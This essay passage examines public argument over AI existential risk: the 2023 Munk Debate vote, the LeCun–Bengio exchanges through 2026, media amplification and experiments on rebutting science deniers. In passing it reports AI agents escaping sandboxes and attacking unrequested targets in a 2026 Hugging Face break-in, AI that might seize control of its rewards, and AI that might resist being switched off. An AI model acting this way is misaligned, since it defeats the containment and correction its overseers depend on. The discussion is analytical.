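Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent were willing to change their minds. Accounts of the final vote differ. Von Wendt saw 61 to 39 at the end of the video, and a commenter later copied a tally of 64 to 36 from the organizer's page. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three points and declares the skeptics the winners, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives four. Rounding could explain the one-point difference. For example, a fall from 67.4 to 63.6 percent would be 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the rounded percentages, 67 and 64, are three points apart.

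In a news item, Munk Debates (2023) claimed that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. But three points was the net swing away from the yes side, which doesn't show how many people switched, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The share who switched could be as low as 3 percent, if nobody joined the yes side, or as high as 69 percent, if 36 percent of the audience left the yes side and all of the 33 percent who had been opponents joined it.

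A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that debate audiences usually move against the majority, and suggested this might be because the larger side has more supporters to lose. If 67 percent of an audience starts on the yes side and each team persuades 12 percent of its opponents, about 8 people in every 100 leave the yes side and 4 join it, which lowers the yes share to 63 percent. To stay at 67 percent, Bengio and Tegmark would have had to win over opponents at about twice the rate they lost supporters.

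Several quite different evenings could have produced the organizer's tally:

| What the audience did | Share voting yes afterwards |
|---|---|
| 3 people in 100 left the yes side and nobody joined it | 67 − 3 = 64% |
| 9% of each side switched | 67 − 6 + 3 = 64% |
| 14% of the yes side and 20% of the no side switched | 67 − 9.4 + 6.6 = 64% |
| Nobody switched, but 35% of the yes side and 40% of the no side answered the final poll | 23.5 ÷ (23.5 + 13.2) = 64% |

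In the third row, Bengio and Tegmark persuade a larger share of the people who initially disagreed with them than LeCun and Mitchell do, but they still lose under the organizer's rules.

The fourth row matters because the closing vote broke down. An attendee reported that the voting page would not load and expected that far fewer people had voted at the end than at the beginning. The organizer later asked for votes by email. It is unclear how many people replied, and skeptics pleased with the debate may have been slightly more likely to do so. Even with a random sample of 500 people from a large audience, chance alone could have shifted the result by about four percentage points either way.

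Von Wendt suspected that the real shift was bigger, because he counted a near tie when people seated behind the stage raised their hands. Switching at equal rates on both sides cannot explain that count, since it would produce a tie only if half of each side changed its mind. But the people behind the stage may have differed from the rest of the audience to begin with, and their shift can't be measured without an earlier count of the same people.

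Even a perfectly run vote would not have shown who argued better, because confidence, familiarity or a likable manner can also persuade people. With two speakers on each side, it is impossible to say whose argument worked. The resolution was vague enough that someone who thought AI would be dangerous without good safety engineering, but expected engineers to do the job, could reasonably have voted either way. The voters were also people who had chosen to attend a debate, not a sample of undecided machine learning researchers. The result is weak evidence that the debate did not move a large majority of its audience toward concern, and little evidence of anything else.

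### Rival readings of the debate

Von Wendt concluded that the concerned side had lost, or at least had done worse than it should have. He thought Bengio and Tegmark had to explain unfamiliar ideas, while Mitchell could use familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology. He also suspected that her dismissals made LeCun look like the moderate on stage. He recommended answering the rules of thumb directly, and perhaps pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, though several commenters thought that pairing was a terrible idea.

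A gap in the debate supports part of his diagnosis. Mitchell argued that a superintelligent machine would understand what people really wanted, and a commenter complained that nobody gave the standard answer, that it might understand and still not care. People who favor replying to skeptics assume that a reply puts the missing argument in front of onlookers. By this commenter's account, onlookers never heard it, even though two prominent opponents were on stage with plenty of time.

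In a later comment, von Wendt compared the debate to warning people that their building is on fire. He argued that if even a few stay after hearing both sides, the person giving the warning has lost. But the comparison assumes that there is a fire, which was the question being debated, and it sets a standard that almost no debate could meet.

Other people on the Effective Altruism Forum thought winning was the wrong test. One argued that the event helped make AI risk a normal subject for public debate, no longer confined to specialist forums and sniping on Twitter, and von Wendt agreed. This is the reverse of Levy's worry about creationists, since here the concerned researchers gained standing by sharing a stage with a famous opponent. The effect is plausible but hard to attribute to one event, because two thirds of the audience accepted the resolution when they arrived, and prominent researchers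 and company executives had recently signed public statements about the danger.

The AI risk skeptic who had commented on LeCun's plan was more worried by the reaction to the debate than by the debate itself. Von Wendt had called Mitchell dismissive, even aggressive, for describing her opponents' fears as "ungrounded speculation". The skeptic replied that Mitchell had politely stated an honest opinion, and warned that hostility toward skeptics could damage the intellectual health of the effective altruism movement. Von Wendt answered that she had dismissed two leading scientists without giving evidence, and neither persuaded the other. Although Bengio argued against the skeptics' team, the skeptic rated him the best of the four debaters because he was calm, stressed his own uncertainty and concentrated on misuse. The skeptic rated Tegmark the worst, partly because he kept asking for probabilities,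 which the skeptic thought would annoy outsiders.

A dissenting reader of von Wendt's LessWrong post had a similarly mixed reaction. This reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved toward Bengio and the concerned side, because the other side had said nothing new. Von Wendt's account, however, lowered the reader's opinion of the concerned side's supporters and left the impression that LessWrong was an echo chamber.

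Few of the researchers who build AI systems recorded what they thought. On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the panelists' arguments largely speculative and said Tegmark had given no credible mechanism by which AI could cause extinction. Marcus makes the same complaint about people worried about AI risk generally. Two people are too few to represent a technical audience, but their comments suggest that such an audience wanted more detail than the live event allowed.

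### How the debaters talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, wrote a more useful analysis than the argument about who won, because he identified five ways in which the two sides were discussing different things.

The first was whether to count future safety work when judging the danger. LeCun thought there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in a city, where an outside observer may say that fires rarely spread, but the fire chief has to treat spreading fires as a serious problem, which is partly why they rarely spread. Byrnes thought this difference caused only a little of the confusion. It probably had more effect on the vote, since an observer and a fire chief could agree on every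 fact and still vote differently.

The speakers also drifted from whether AI poses a threat to when it might, and to whether language models would pose one. Byrnes blamed his own side for some of this, because Bengio came close to implying that the danger was worth worrying about only if superhuman AI was less than 20 years away. A meteor due to hit the Earth in a century would still be an existential threat. Bengio may just have put it badly on stage, since he had told The Hub before the debate that he would worry even if such AI were 20 or 30 years away.

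All four kept shifting from how large the danger is to what governments should do about it. Byrnes thinks AI risk is very serious but was weakly against a ban on large training runs that others had proposed, so he had reason to want the two questions kept separate. Mitchell in particular argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that this assumes the answer to the question under debate, because talk of extinction is a distraction only if extinction is very unlikely. He also complained that both sides chose arguments partly for the mood they created. That may help win a debate, but it makes it harder for listeners to tell who is right.

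Byrnes then tried to say what would change his opponents' minds. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build an obedient human-level machine. Byrnes thinks LeCun's design would produce machines that pursue their own interests, and he expects that accepting this technical point would undermine many of LeCun's other arguments. For instance, LeCun argues that good people can use safe AI to stop dangerous AI, which requires that someone can build safe AI. With Mitchell, Byrnes would start with her confidence that human-level machines are far off. He argued that thirty years is a long time in AI research and that nobody should be 99 percent sure what researchers won't achieve in that time.

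Some of this depends on Byrnes being right about LeCun's design, which LeCun would dispute. But Byrnes's list, which he wrote after the debate, turns a vague quarrel into questions that specialists could work on. The debate may have been useful mainly because it gave him material for this analysis. If so, its effect on undecided researchers would depend on how many of them read the analysis, and the audience vote could not have measured that.

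### LeCun and Bengio since the debate

In October 2023, LeCun wrote a Facebook post urging AI scientists who thought the technology was reliable, whom he saw as a "silent majority", to speak up. Bengio replied under the post, which drew more than 150 comments, many from well-known people in the field, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. Bengio said that nobody yet knew how to make powerful AI safe, and compared releasing such systems freely to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that designing for safety was better than imagining catastrophes, that companies already spent a lot on safety, and that AI was meant to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins and Microsoft, supported the weapons analogy.

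Much of this was about policy, the change of subject that Byrnes had complained about. LeCun and Bengio disagreed about who should have access to powerful models as well as about how dangerous the models were. LeCun's appeal to a majority also made the dispute partly about how many researchers agreed with him, which a Facebook argument among a few famous people could not settle.

Later that month Ng accused big technology companies of lying about the risks to get regulation that would shut out competitors. Hinton answered that this theory did not fit his having left Google so that he could speak freely. LeCun sided with Ng on policy and told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to lock up AI research, according to Business Insider. But he did not go as far as Ng about motives. In VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*,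 LeCun says that he had not used the word "lying" and that some of the executives are genuinely worried but wrong. The quarrel at least showed onlookers a difference between two skeptics they might have lumped together.

LeCun then posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that people can disagree on important things "but still be good friends". A year earlier, he and Hinton had sided against Marcus, who said that deep learning had hit a wall. The leading researchers' alliances depended on the question, and their disagreement about extinction had not ended old friendships. LeCun's exchange with Yudkowsky was much more hostile, so personal history may affect the tone of these arguments as much as the subject does.

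LeCun and Bengio returned to the argument about goals when they discussed safety again in December 2024. Soha's *Sẽ ra sao nếu AI không đồng ý tắt máy?* ("What if AI doesn't agree to shut down?") reports that LeCun said AI is not dangerous unless people give it particular motives. Bengio agreed that the danger depended on motives and asked how bad ones might arise. He said that people could build them in deliberately, and that a machine that learned to earn rewards might also learn to take control of the rewards.

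By February 2026, Bengio and LeCun's disagreement had shifted to how AI should be designed. After Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, LeCun wrote a post that *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. In LeCun's summary, Bengio wants AI that makes predictions without any goal, like an idealized scientist, because goals could give a system dangerous drives. LeCun recommended "the exact opposite". He thinks a system needs an objective to do anything useful, and that engineers should build AI that can only pursue the goals people give it, within safety limits it cannot break.

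LeCun and Bengio agreed that language models are intrinsically unsafe. LeCun said this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He had also called them unsafe before the Munk Debate, but at the debate he was defending the claim that AI posed no existential threat. In the post, he put the agreement next to the disagreement, showing that both men distrust today's main AI technology but want opposite replacements for it. That is more useful to an engineer than a yes or no answer about extinction.

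They may still have been using "objective" in different senses. A system that only predicts has an objective in LeCun's sense, which is accuracy, but it doesn't need to have goals for what happens in the world, and those goals are what Bengio fears. LeCun's proposal has the same problem as the coffee robot, since his safety limits would have to cover the forcefield as well as the button. By his account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face later that year were obeying people too, so his systems would need much better limits than the sandboxes that failed.

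Seven years of argument do not seem to have changed LeCun's mind about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) describes him in October 2026 as still putting the chance close to zero. He may even have become more doubtful that dangerous machines are near. Byrnes understood him in 2023 to think that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. Asked in Delhi whether superintelligence was coming soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). But superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, so the two views may be consistent.

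Bengio did change his mind. In the 2019 thread he thought such machines were "not for tomorrow", agreed with LeCun that the real issues were unlike the Terminator, and hoped that engineers could train machines to have good values. By June 2023 he was arguing for the Munk resolution. He told The Hub that recent advances in AI had changed his mind, and he did not credit any debate. But he had been reading AI safety papers occasionally for about a decade, and in 2019 he could already explain Russell's argument well. Knowing the argument may have helped him see why the new systems mattered. If public arguments sometimes work that slowly, a poll taken right after a debate would miss much of their effect, including any harm.

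## How much attention public disputes give the skeptics

Most people who come across a dispute about AI risk see a headline and perhaps one quotation, unlike Bengio, who read and argued about the subject for years before he changed his mind. Those who advise against answering skeptics fear that even this brief exposure helps the skeptic. Researchers can test part of that fear by counting articles, views and shares, but it is harder to know how much attention the skeptic would have had without the dispute.

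### A rule for obscure views

The media scholar Whitney Phillips did much to make journalists worry about amplification. In *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) used interviews with 50 people who knew the news business closely to examine how reporters had covered trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 US presidential election. She concluded that coverage made these groups much more visible than they would otherwise have been, even when the reporter was plainly hostile to them.

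Phillips's main test for reporters is whether a story has reached a "tipping point", meaning it has spread beyond the community where it began. If a hoax is circulating on only one forum, a newspaper that debunks it introduces it to nearly all of its readers. Once the hoax is everywhere, ignoring it no longer keeps it from spreading. Phillips also asks whether the coverage would do any good and whom it might hurt.

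Interviews are good evidence of what troubled these journalists, but they can't show how much visibility the coverage added. The journalists were also torn between the dangers of publicizing something and the dangers of ignoring it, such as leaving the story to a reporter who understood it less well.

Phillips cites one measurement, an experiment by King, Schneer and White (2017) in which mostly small news outlets published stories on dates the researchers chose at random. Over the following week, the extra social media posts about each subject added up to about 63 percent of a normal day's total. So news coverage gets people talking about a subject, though that figure doesn't measure which side of an argument benefits.

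The claim about how attention spreads might still apply to LeCun, though he is not an obscure troll and AI skepticism is nothing like white nationalism. Read simply, the tipping point rule implies that answering him does no harm, because he passed the point long ago. Phillips accepted something close to this in a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *Journalists have to walk a fine line, says disinformation expert Whitney Phillips* (2019). She says that a mass shooting passes the tipping point at once, so reporters have to decide how to cover it rather than whether to.

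But a skeptic's fame is only a rough guide to the share of viewers who are new to the claim, which is what matters in the break-even example. People can know a man's name without knowing his arguments. LeCun was already famous in 2026, but his explanation of the Hugging Face break-in was new. Nearly every machine learning researcher has heard of him, while many legislators probably have not, so he may be past the tipping point with researchers but not with legislators.

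Two of the harms Phillips lists seem more relevant to AI than the fear of making someone more famous. She warns that amplification favors certain kinds of personality and oversimplifies complicated disputes. Both can happen to people who are already famous, and both happened to LeCun in October 2026.

### From Amodei's essay to LeCun's insult

The concerned side made the news first that autumn. Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and over 150 million the next day, according to Forlini (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months AI could be capable of leading a swarm that takes over the entire internet, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry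 Needs to Slow Down* (2026). He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and asked the US government to consider antitrust waivers so that companies could set safety standards together. He also wanted democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies would not speed up while American ones held back.

According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), Amodei said nobody should dismiss the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off. He described the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly said they agreed with him about slowing down.

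On 1 October Fortune published Forlini's interview with LeCun, who blamed the same break-in on leaky sandboxes. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. Engineers could investigate this disagreement. Better isolation should stop the attacks if LeCun is right, but if Amodei is right, more capable agents will keep finding ways out, and companies will need time to learn how to change what the agents try to do.

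The remark that made the headlines was about Amodei's relationship to effective altruism. LeCun said that Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism, but is "totally into it". He then called Amodei "completely deluded", and later in the conversation "crazy". Forlini notes that Amodei has denied being an effective altruist.

Other outlets picked up the interview by the next day. The technology site The Next Web put the insult in the headline of its story, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), and the leaky sandboxes in the line below. In Italy, the headline of *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) quoted LeCun calling Amodei crazy and completely deluded. The French site Developpez.com led with LeCun not fearing extinction and added that he thought Amodei was deluding himself about it.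 The Argentine site El Destape also covered the interview.

The headlines in Fortune, The Next Web, the Italian site and Developpez.com all included some form of the insult, and none mentioned the sandboxes. Fortune and Developpez.com included LeCun's position on extinction in their headlines, but not his reason for it. Developpez.com's French headline also linked the insult to extinction, although LeCun had just been talking about Amodei's ties to a funder.

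In the body of their articles, Constantin, De Agostini and El Destape all explained that LeCun blamed poorly isolated systems. De Agostini also reported that LeCun worries less about extinction than about large companies shaping regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Someone who saw only the headlines would have learned that LeCun has a low opinion of Amodei, but nothing that would help them judge whether AI is dangerous. The interview therefore drew some extra attention to LeCun's arguments, but much more to his opinion of Amodei.

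Eleven days after the interview, LeCun spoke to reporters in Seoul. 박's article contained no insult, and its headline reported that LeCun had called AI domination of humanity science fiction and rejected calls to slow development. This is weak evidence because the event and the reporter were different, but it suggests that LeCun's position is more likely to lead the story when his remarks don't include an insult.

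### Marcus answers a television interview

Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* on 10 September, after Coxon told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Here the skeptic was replying to a warning, so any extra attention could go to the people he was criticizing.

Marcus said that Coxon was in a position to testify to what many people at the two companies think. He also reproduced parts of Coxon's thread, along with Hubinger's post supporting it, which by then had 37.2 million views. Readers who came for a rebuttal therefore probably also saw a fair amount of the opposing case.

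Marcus thinks the people he calls doomers are "fabulous at getting publicity" but bad at changing anything. As examples of their publicity, he lists two bestselling books, Coxon's thread and the open letter calling for a pause. If he is right about the publicity, concerned researchers who fear giving skeptics a platform may have misjudged which side has the larger audience. Millions of views don't necessarily mean agreement, though, and some people surely shared Coxon's post to mock it.

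The warnings also brought readers to Marcus. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the technology blogger Hamiel calls Coxon's claim preposterous and refers readers to Marcus's article. Hamiel says he hadn't wanted to write about the subject, but the story kept circulating. His referral probably reached people who were already skeptical.

A writer at Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, recommended an earlier post by Marcus for a different reason. The writer had seen mostly left-leaning critics of AI dismiss the warnings as scare tactics, and wanted to give readers a range of views. The writer concluded from the post that Coxon was too alarmist about timing but that people should not laugh him off. The referral sent readers to a skeptic, but it should not be counted as a gain for skepticism, because the writer used the skeptic's article as a reason to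 take a warning more seriously.

### Opponents, journalists and the skeptics themselves

In both cases concerned people spoke first and a skeptic responded, so neither shows what happens when a concerned researcher answers a skeptic. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei made extinction a news story, and reporters covering such a story look for someone who disagrees. 박, for example, introduced LeCun's remarks in Seoul by describing the concerns Amodei and Altman had raised. Concerned researchers can therefore bring skeptics attention without mentioning them, and a policy of not replying to skeptics would not prevent this.

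But LeCun also criticizes Amodei without such openings. When LeCun was still at Meta, a Threads user asked him whether Amodei was a doomer or a hype merchant. According to The Decoder, he answered that Amodei was either dishonest or had a "huge superiority complex", and called him "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". So the French editor's version of the October insult was at least close to something LeCun had said before.

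In April 2026 LeCun restarted the argument himself, writing on X that Amodei knew "absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect jobs. When another user pointed out that he was responding to an old interview, he said it was still wrong, the Indian magazine Business Today reported in *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. In May, four months before Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) reported his criticism of warnings about AI and jobs. LeCun could evidently get press coverage without the September warnings, and his interview with Forlini might have happened without them too, since he had a new company to talk about.

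Journalists decided which of his remarks to put first. They had some reason to choose the insult, because a quarrel between two well-known men is easier to explain than the design of a test environment. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, an article on the technology news site Big Technology, complained that only two opinions were getting through that September: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are just marketing. This is one observer's impression, not a count, but if it is accurate, the publicity helped Ng's suspicion about motives more than it helped LeCun's argument about engineering, and it left out everyone in between.

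Opponents sometimes create the attention directly. After Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, podcasters and debating societies made many offers to host it before Pinker had replied. Alexander exaggerates the story a lot for comic effect, and he apologizes for unintentionally harassing Pinker, but nobody would have made those offers without his challenge. The challenge also prompted Pinker to set out his arguments in an open letter, which Alexander then discussed with his own readers.

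An opponent's contempt can also become part of a skeptic's reputation. *„Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren“* ("Investors will lose a lot of money"), Stephan's German newspaper interview with Marcus about the limits of language models, opens with OpenAI's custom emoji of his displeased face and Altman publicly calling him a troll. The insults now help to present Marcus as the man who stood up to a powerful industry. Altman would have done better to say nothing or to answer the criticism.

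### Counts of news coverage and social media sharing

Larger counts from other subjects are useful because a few vivid cases can mislead. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 expert climate scientists across about 200,000 research publications and about 100,000 English-language media articles on climate change. The contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles than the scientists. In mainstream outlets alone, the difference was 1 percent.

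Most of the contrarians' advantage therefore came from outside the mainstream press. If half of the scientists' appearances were in mainstream outlets, for example, then for every 100 appearances by scientists, the contrarians would have had about 50 in the mainstream and 99 elsewhere, compared with the scientists' 50 in each. A concerned researcher who turns down a newspaper debate to limit a skeptic's reach may be cutting off the less important source of attention.

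Climate scientists and climate skeptics get nearly equal coverage in the mainstream press. That is not obviously reassuring, because the scientists have far more expertise and a strong consensus. Experiments on false balance test how such equal treatment affects audiences. AI researchers have no consensus on risk that would establish how much coverage each side should get.

The result also depends on which people are selected. Petersen and colleagues compared expert scientists with prominent contrarians, who are likely to be in the news. The choice was sensitive enough that they later removed individuals' names from some of the figures. *Addendum* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2020) explains how they selected the two groups. A similar study of AI would be even harder to set up. LeCun would be on any list of skeptics, but an article that quotes Marcus may be on either side.

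Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analyzed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organizations and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about the poster's own side. Each additional word referring to the opposing side was associated with 67 percent higher odds that a post would be shared. Emotional language was much more weakly associated with sharing.

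If AI disputes work the same way, a post attacking LeCun will be shared more than one explaining why an AI system might resist being switched off. That would tempt people who want an audience to write attacks, and onlookers would probably see a disproportionate number of them. It may also explain why the October insult spread so easily. But AI researchers' camps are much less distinct than political parties. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, a study of news sharing, suggests that people may have shared LeCun's remark because it was unpleasant, not because it was aimed at the other side.

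*Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by American partisan accounts after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after Joe Biden ended his campaign eight days later. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement, but expressions of solidarity became much more important immediately after a threat to a group's own leader. An attack on a respected skeptic might therefore lead his admirers to express support for him, which would give him the most useful kind of attention.

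Rathje and colleagues measured how widely a post is shared, not how it affects the person it attacks. Every headline that included LeCun's insult also named Amodei, so some readers may have looked up Amodei's essay. Wide sharing is also not harmful in itself. By the break-even rule, an attack that is shared more widely than a calm explanation is worse only if it draws a larger share of newcomers, persuades fewer of the people who see it, or hardens the views of more of them.

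### Measuring what a reply adds

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a reply, not even the counts from September 2026, which come closest to measuring attention in the AI dispute itself. Coxon's post gained some 40 million views between the two press reports, after Hubinger had backed it, but nobody knows how many it would have gained without his support. Public mood was also changing. Fortune (2026) argues that earlier resignations from AI companies made less of an impression partly because they came before most Americans had turned against data centers. If a skeptic's press coverage doubled that month, growing interest in AI might explain the whole increase.

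Comparing skeptics who get a reply with those who don't would help separate the effect of the reply from growing interest in the subject. In an invented example, one skeptic appears in 20 articles in the week before a prominent researcher answers him and 50 in the week after, while another skeptic, whom nobody answers, goes from 4 to 8. If interest in the subject doubled everyone's coverage, the first skeptic would have reached 40 articles without the reply, so the reply accounts for at most 10 of the 30 extra articles. The true number may be lower, because researchers tend to answer skeptics who are already attracting attention.

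Choosing at random which posts to answer could remove that bias. A group of concerned researchers could watch several skeptics' social media accounts and pick out posts they would normally want to answer. For each post, a coin toss would decide whether one of them replies. A week later, they would compare views, shares and press mentions for the answered and unanswered posts. They could also randomly choose which replies name the skeptic and which address only the claim, to test whether a researcher can answer an argument without promoting the person who made it.

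The size of the trial would depend on how much views vary from post to post. Suppose that views have a standard deviation of one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, so that a post one standard deviation above the middle gets about 2.7 times as many views as a typical one. The trial would then need the following numbers of posts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect:

| Increase in a typical post's views caused by a reply | Posts needed in each group |
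|---|---|
| 100% | 33 |
| 50% | 96 |
| 20% | 472 |

A small team could manage the first two. An amplification effect too small to detect that way would rarely be enough on its own to make replying a mistake. The researchers would still need to survey some viewers to learn how many were new to the claim, how many worked in machine learning, and whether they remembered the argument or only the quarrel.

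Other people would keep answering LeCun whichever way the coin landed, so the trial would measure how much one more reply adds to the attention he already gets. An individual researcher needs to know that amount when deciding whether to post.

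## Experiments on answering a speaker or leaving the claim unanswered

The break-even rule depends on the attention a reply attracts and on *u*, the share of a skeptic's effect on the audience that the reply undoes. Psychologists have come close to measuring *u* for vaccines, climate change and genetically modified food, though not for AI risk. Philipp Schmid of the University of Erfurt and colleagues ran three sets of experiments on how audiences react when a speaker who rejects established science is answered or goes unanswered. They call such speakers deniers. The term fits the speakers in their experiments but not the skeptics in the AI dispute, and this difference limits how far the results apply to someone like LeCun.

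### Six experiments on replying to a denier

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six online experiments with 1,773 people. In five of them, participants learned about dysomeria, a fictitious disease, and a recommended vaccine against it. They then read an interview with a man who opposed the vaccine, or, in the first experiment, heard it as a radio program. In one version, a Mr Miller argues that nobody should expect people to get vaccinated until the vaccine is 100 percent safe. The remaining experiment used a debate about climate change.

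Chance decided what each participant saw next. Some saw a topic rebuttal, which answers with facts about the subject, such as that independent laboratories check every batch of the vaccine. Others saw a technique rebuttal, which exposes a misleading way of arguing. Here it pointed out that no medical product can guarantee complete safety, not even aspirin, so Miller had set an impossible standard. Schmid and Betsch used a 2 by 2 design, in which each kind of rebuttal is either present or absent:

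| | No technique rebuttal | Technique rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| **No topic rebuttal** | The denier speaks and nobody answers | The advocate exposes the technique |
| **Topic rebuttal** | The advocate gives the facts | The advocate does both |

Participants rated their intention to get vaccinated (or to act against climate change) before and after the debate. In all but the first experiment, they also rated their attitude, meaning how necessary or beneficial they thought it was.

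To combine the six experiments, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size:

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) ÷ *SD* × (1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9))

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *SD* is the standard deviation of people's scores, and *N* is the number of people. The correction is under 1 percent even for the smallest experiment, which had 112 participants. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a *g* of 0.32 is a difference of 8 points.

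| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the debate, compared with before, across all four groups | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Any reply, compared with no reply | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with none | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with none | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Both rebuttals, compared with one | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The debate made people less favorable to vaccination or climate action, most of all when nobody answered the denier. Both kinds of rebuttal reduced this effect. Using both may have been slightly better than using one, but chance could easily explain a difference that small.

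The figures for each kind of rebuttal understate how much replying helped. Suppose people lose 15 points when nobody answers and 5 points after any reply. The two groups that saw a technique rebuttal then lose an average of 5 points, while the two that did not lose an average of 10, because one of them saw a topic rebuttal. The technique rebuttal seems to save 5 points, but it saves 10 compared with silence. The second row is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to answer.

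Single experiments gave less consistent results. Technique rebuttals had no detectable effect in the third experiment, and topic rebuttals had no detectable effect on attitudes in the second, fourth or fifth. Both kinds worked in the largest experiment, with 921 Americans. In the climate experiment, the denier lowered people's attitude scores but did not measurably reduce their intention to act. Exposing his technique made the drop in attitude scores smaller. But those 148 participants were hardly undecided, since their average attitude score at the start was 92 out of 100.

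Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replies backfired, even among people with little confidence in vaccines or among American conservatives. The unanswered denier did the most harm to these groups, and they also gained the most from a reply. By that measure, the denier pushed opinions apart and the reply brought them closer together, which is the opposite of belief polarization. The researchers treat these group comparisons as only suggestive because they did not design the experiments to test them.

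They also tried to find out why replies worked. In different experiments, they tested whether exposing the denier's technique made him seem less persuasive, made the advocate's arguments seem stronger, or taught people to recognize persuasion. None of these explained the benefit, so it is harder to predict which features of a reply would matter in an argument about AI.

### Debates that do harm even with a reply

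A reply usually reduced the damage without removing it. In five of the six experiments, debates generally left people less favorable to the scientific position than before, even when an advocate took part. Schmid and Betsch warn advocates not to expect too much.

Their third experiment allows a rough estimate of *u*. The researchers invited its 201 participants back a week later, and 152 gave usable answers. Among people who heard no reply, intention to get vaccinated fell immediately after the debate by 12.2 points in those who later came back and 25.3 points in those who did not. Among people who heard both rebuttals, it fell by 5.7 and 0.9 points, respectively. Each full group's average drop must lie between its two figures, so the rebuttals undid at least 53 percent (1 − 5.7 ÷ 12.2) and at most 96 percent (1 − 0.9 ÷ 25.3) of the denier's effect.

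The break-even example assumed 60 percent, near the bottom of that range. At 53 percent with no hardening, replying does more good than harm as long as newcomers make up less than 53 percent of the exchange's viewers. These groups had only about 50 people each, so the true range could be wider.

Schmid and Betsch did not analyze the answers participants gave a week later because the people who dropped out differed between groups. The denier had an unusually strong influence on those who dropped out of the no-reply group, but hardly any on those who dropped out of the group with both rebuttals. Comparing only the people who came back would probably have made the reply look less useful than it was. The experiments therefore do not show whether the benefit of a reply lasts even a week.

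Schmid and Betsch generally recommend that advocates take part, except when an advocate's refusal would cancel the event. The break-even rule agrees with this exception. If nobody would have heard the denier without the event, every viewer is a newcomer, so *s* is 1. A reply undoes less than the whole effect, so *u* is below 1 and taking part does harm.

This exception rarely applies to LeCun, because his posts and interviews appear whether or not anyone answers them. It might apply to a stage debate if the organizer could not find another opponent. Otherwise, refusing would only change who replies, possibly to someone worse at it. Vaccine advocates face a similar problem. A writer at Science-Based Medicine who looked at the evidence on live debates still doubted that they were a good idea, but concluded that science communicators could not avoid them entirely.

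### Outnumbering the denier and warning the audience

A debate with one speaker on each side can suggest that experts are evenly divided when they are not. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested two ways of correcting this impression, which is called false balance. They showed 887 students in Germany a mock television discussion about the dysomeria vaccine, with three advocates for vaccination and three deniers in some versions, and five advocates and one denier in others.

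Outnumbering the denier with advocates did not help. In the first experiment, with 101 students, it seemed to help slightly when an advocate replied and to do slight harm when all the advocates stayed silent, but this pattern did not appear in the second experiment, with 390 students. At most one person on each side spoke in these two experiments, so the extra advocates only showed which side had more people. In the third experiment, with 396 students, everyone spoke and the same arguments were divided among them, but the extra advocates still made no detectable difference. However, they all worked for the same agency, which may have made them seem less independent.

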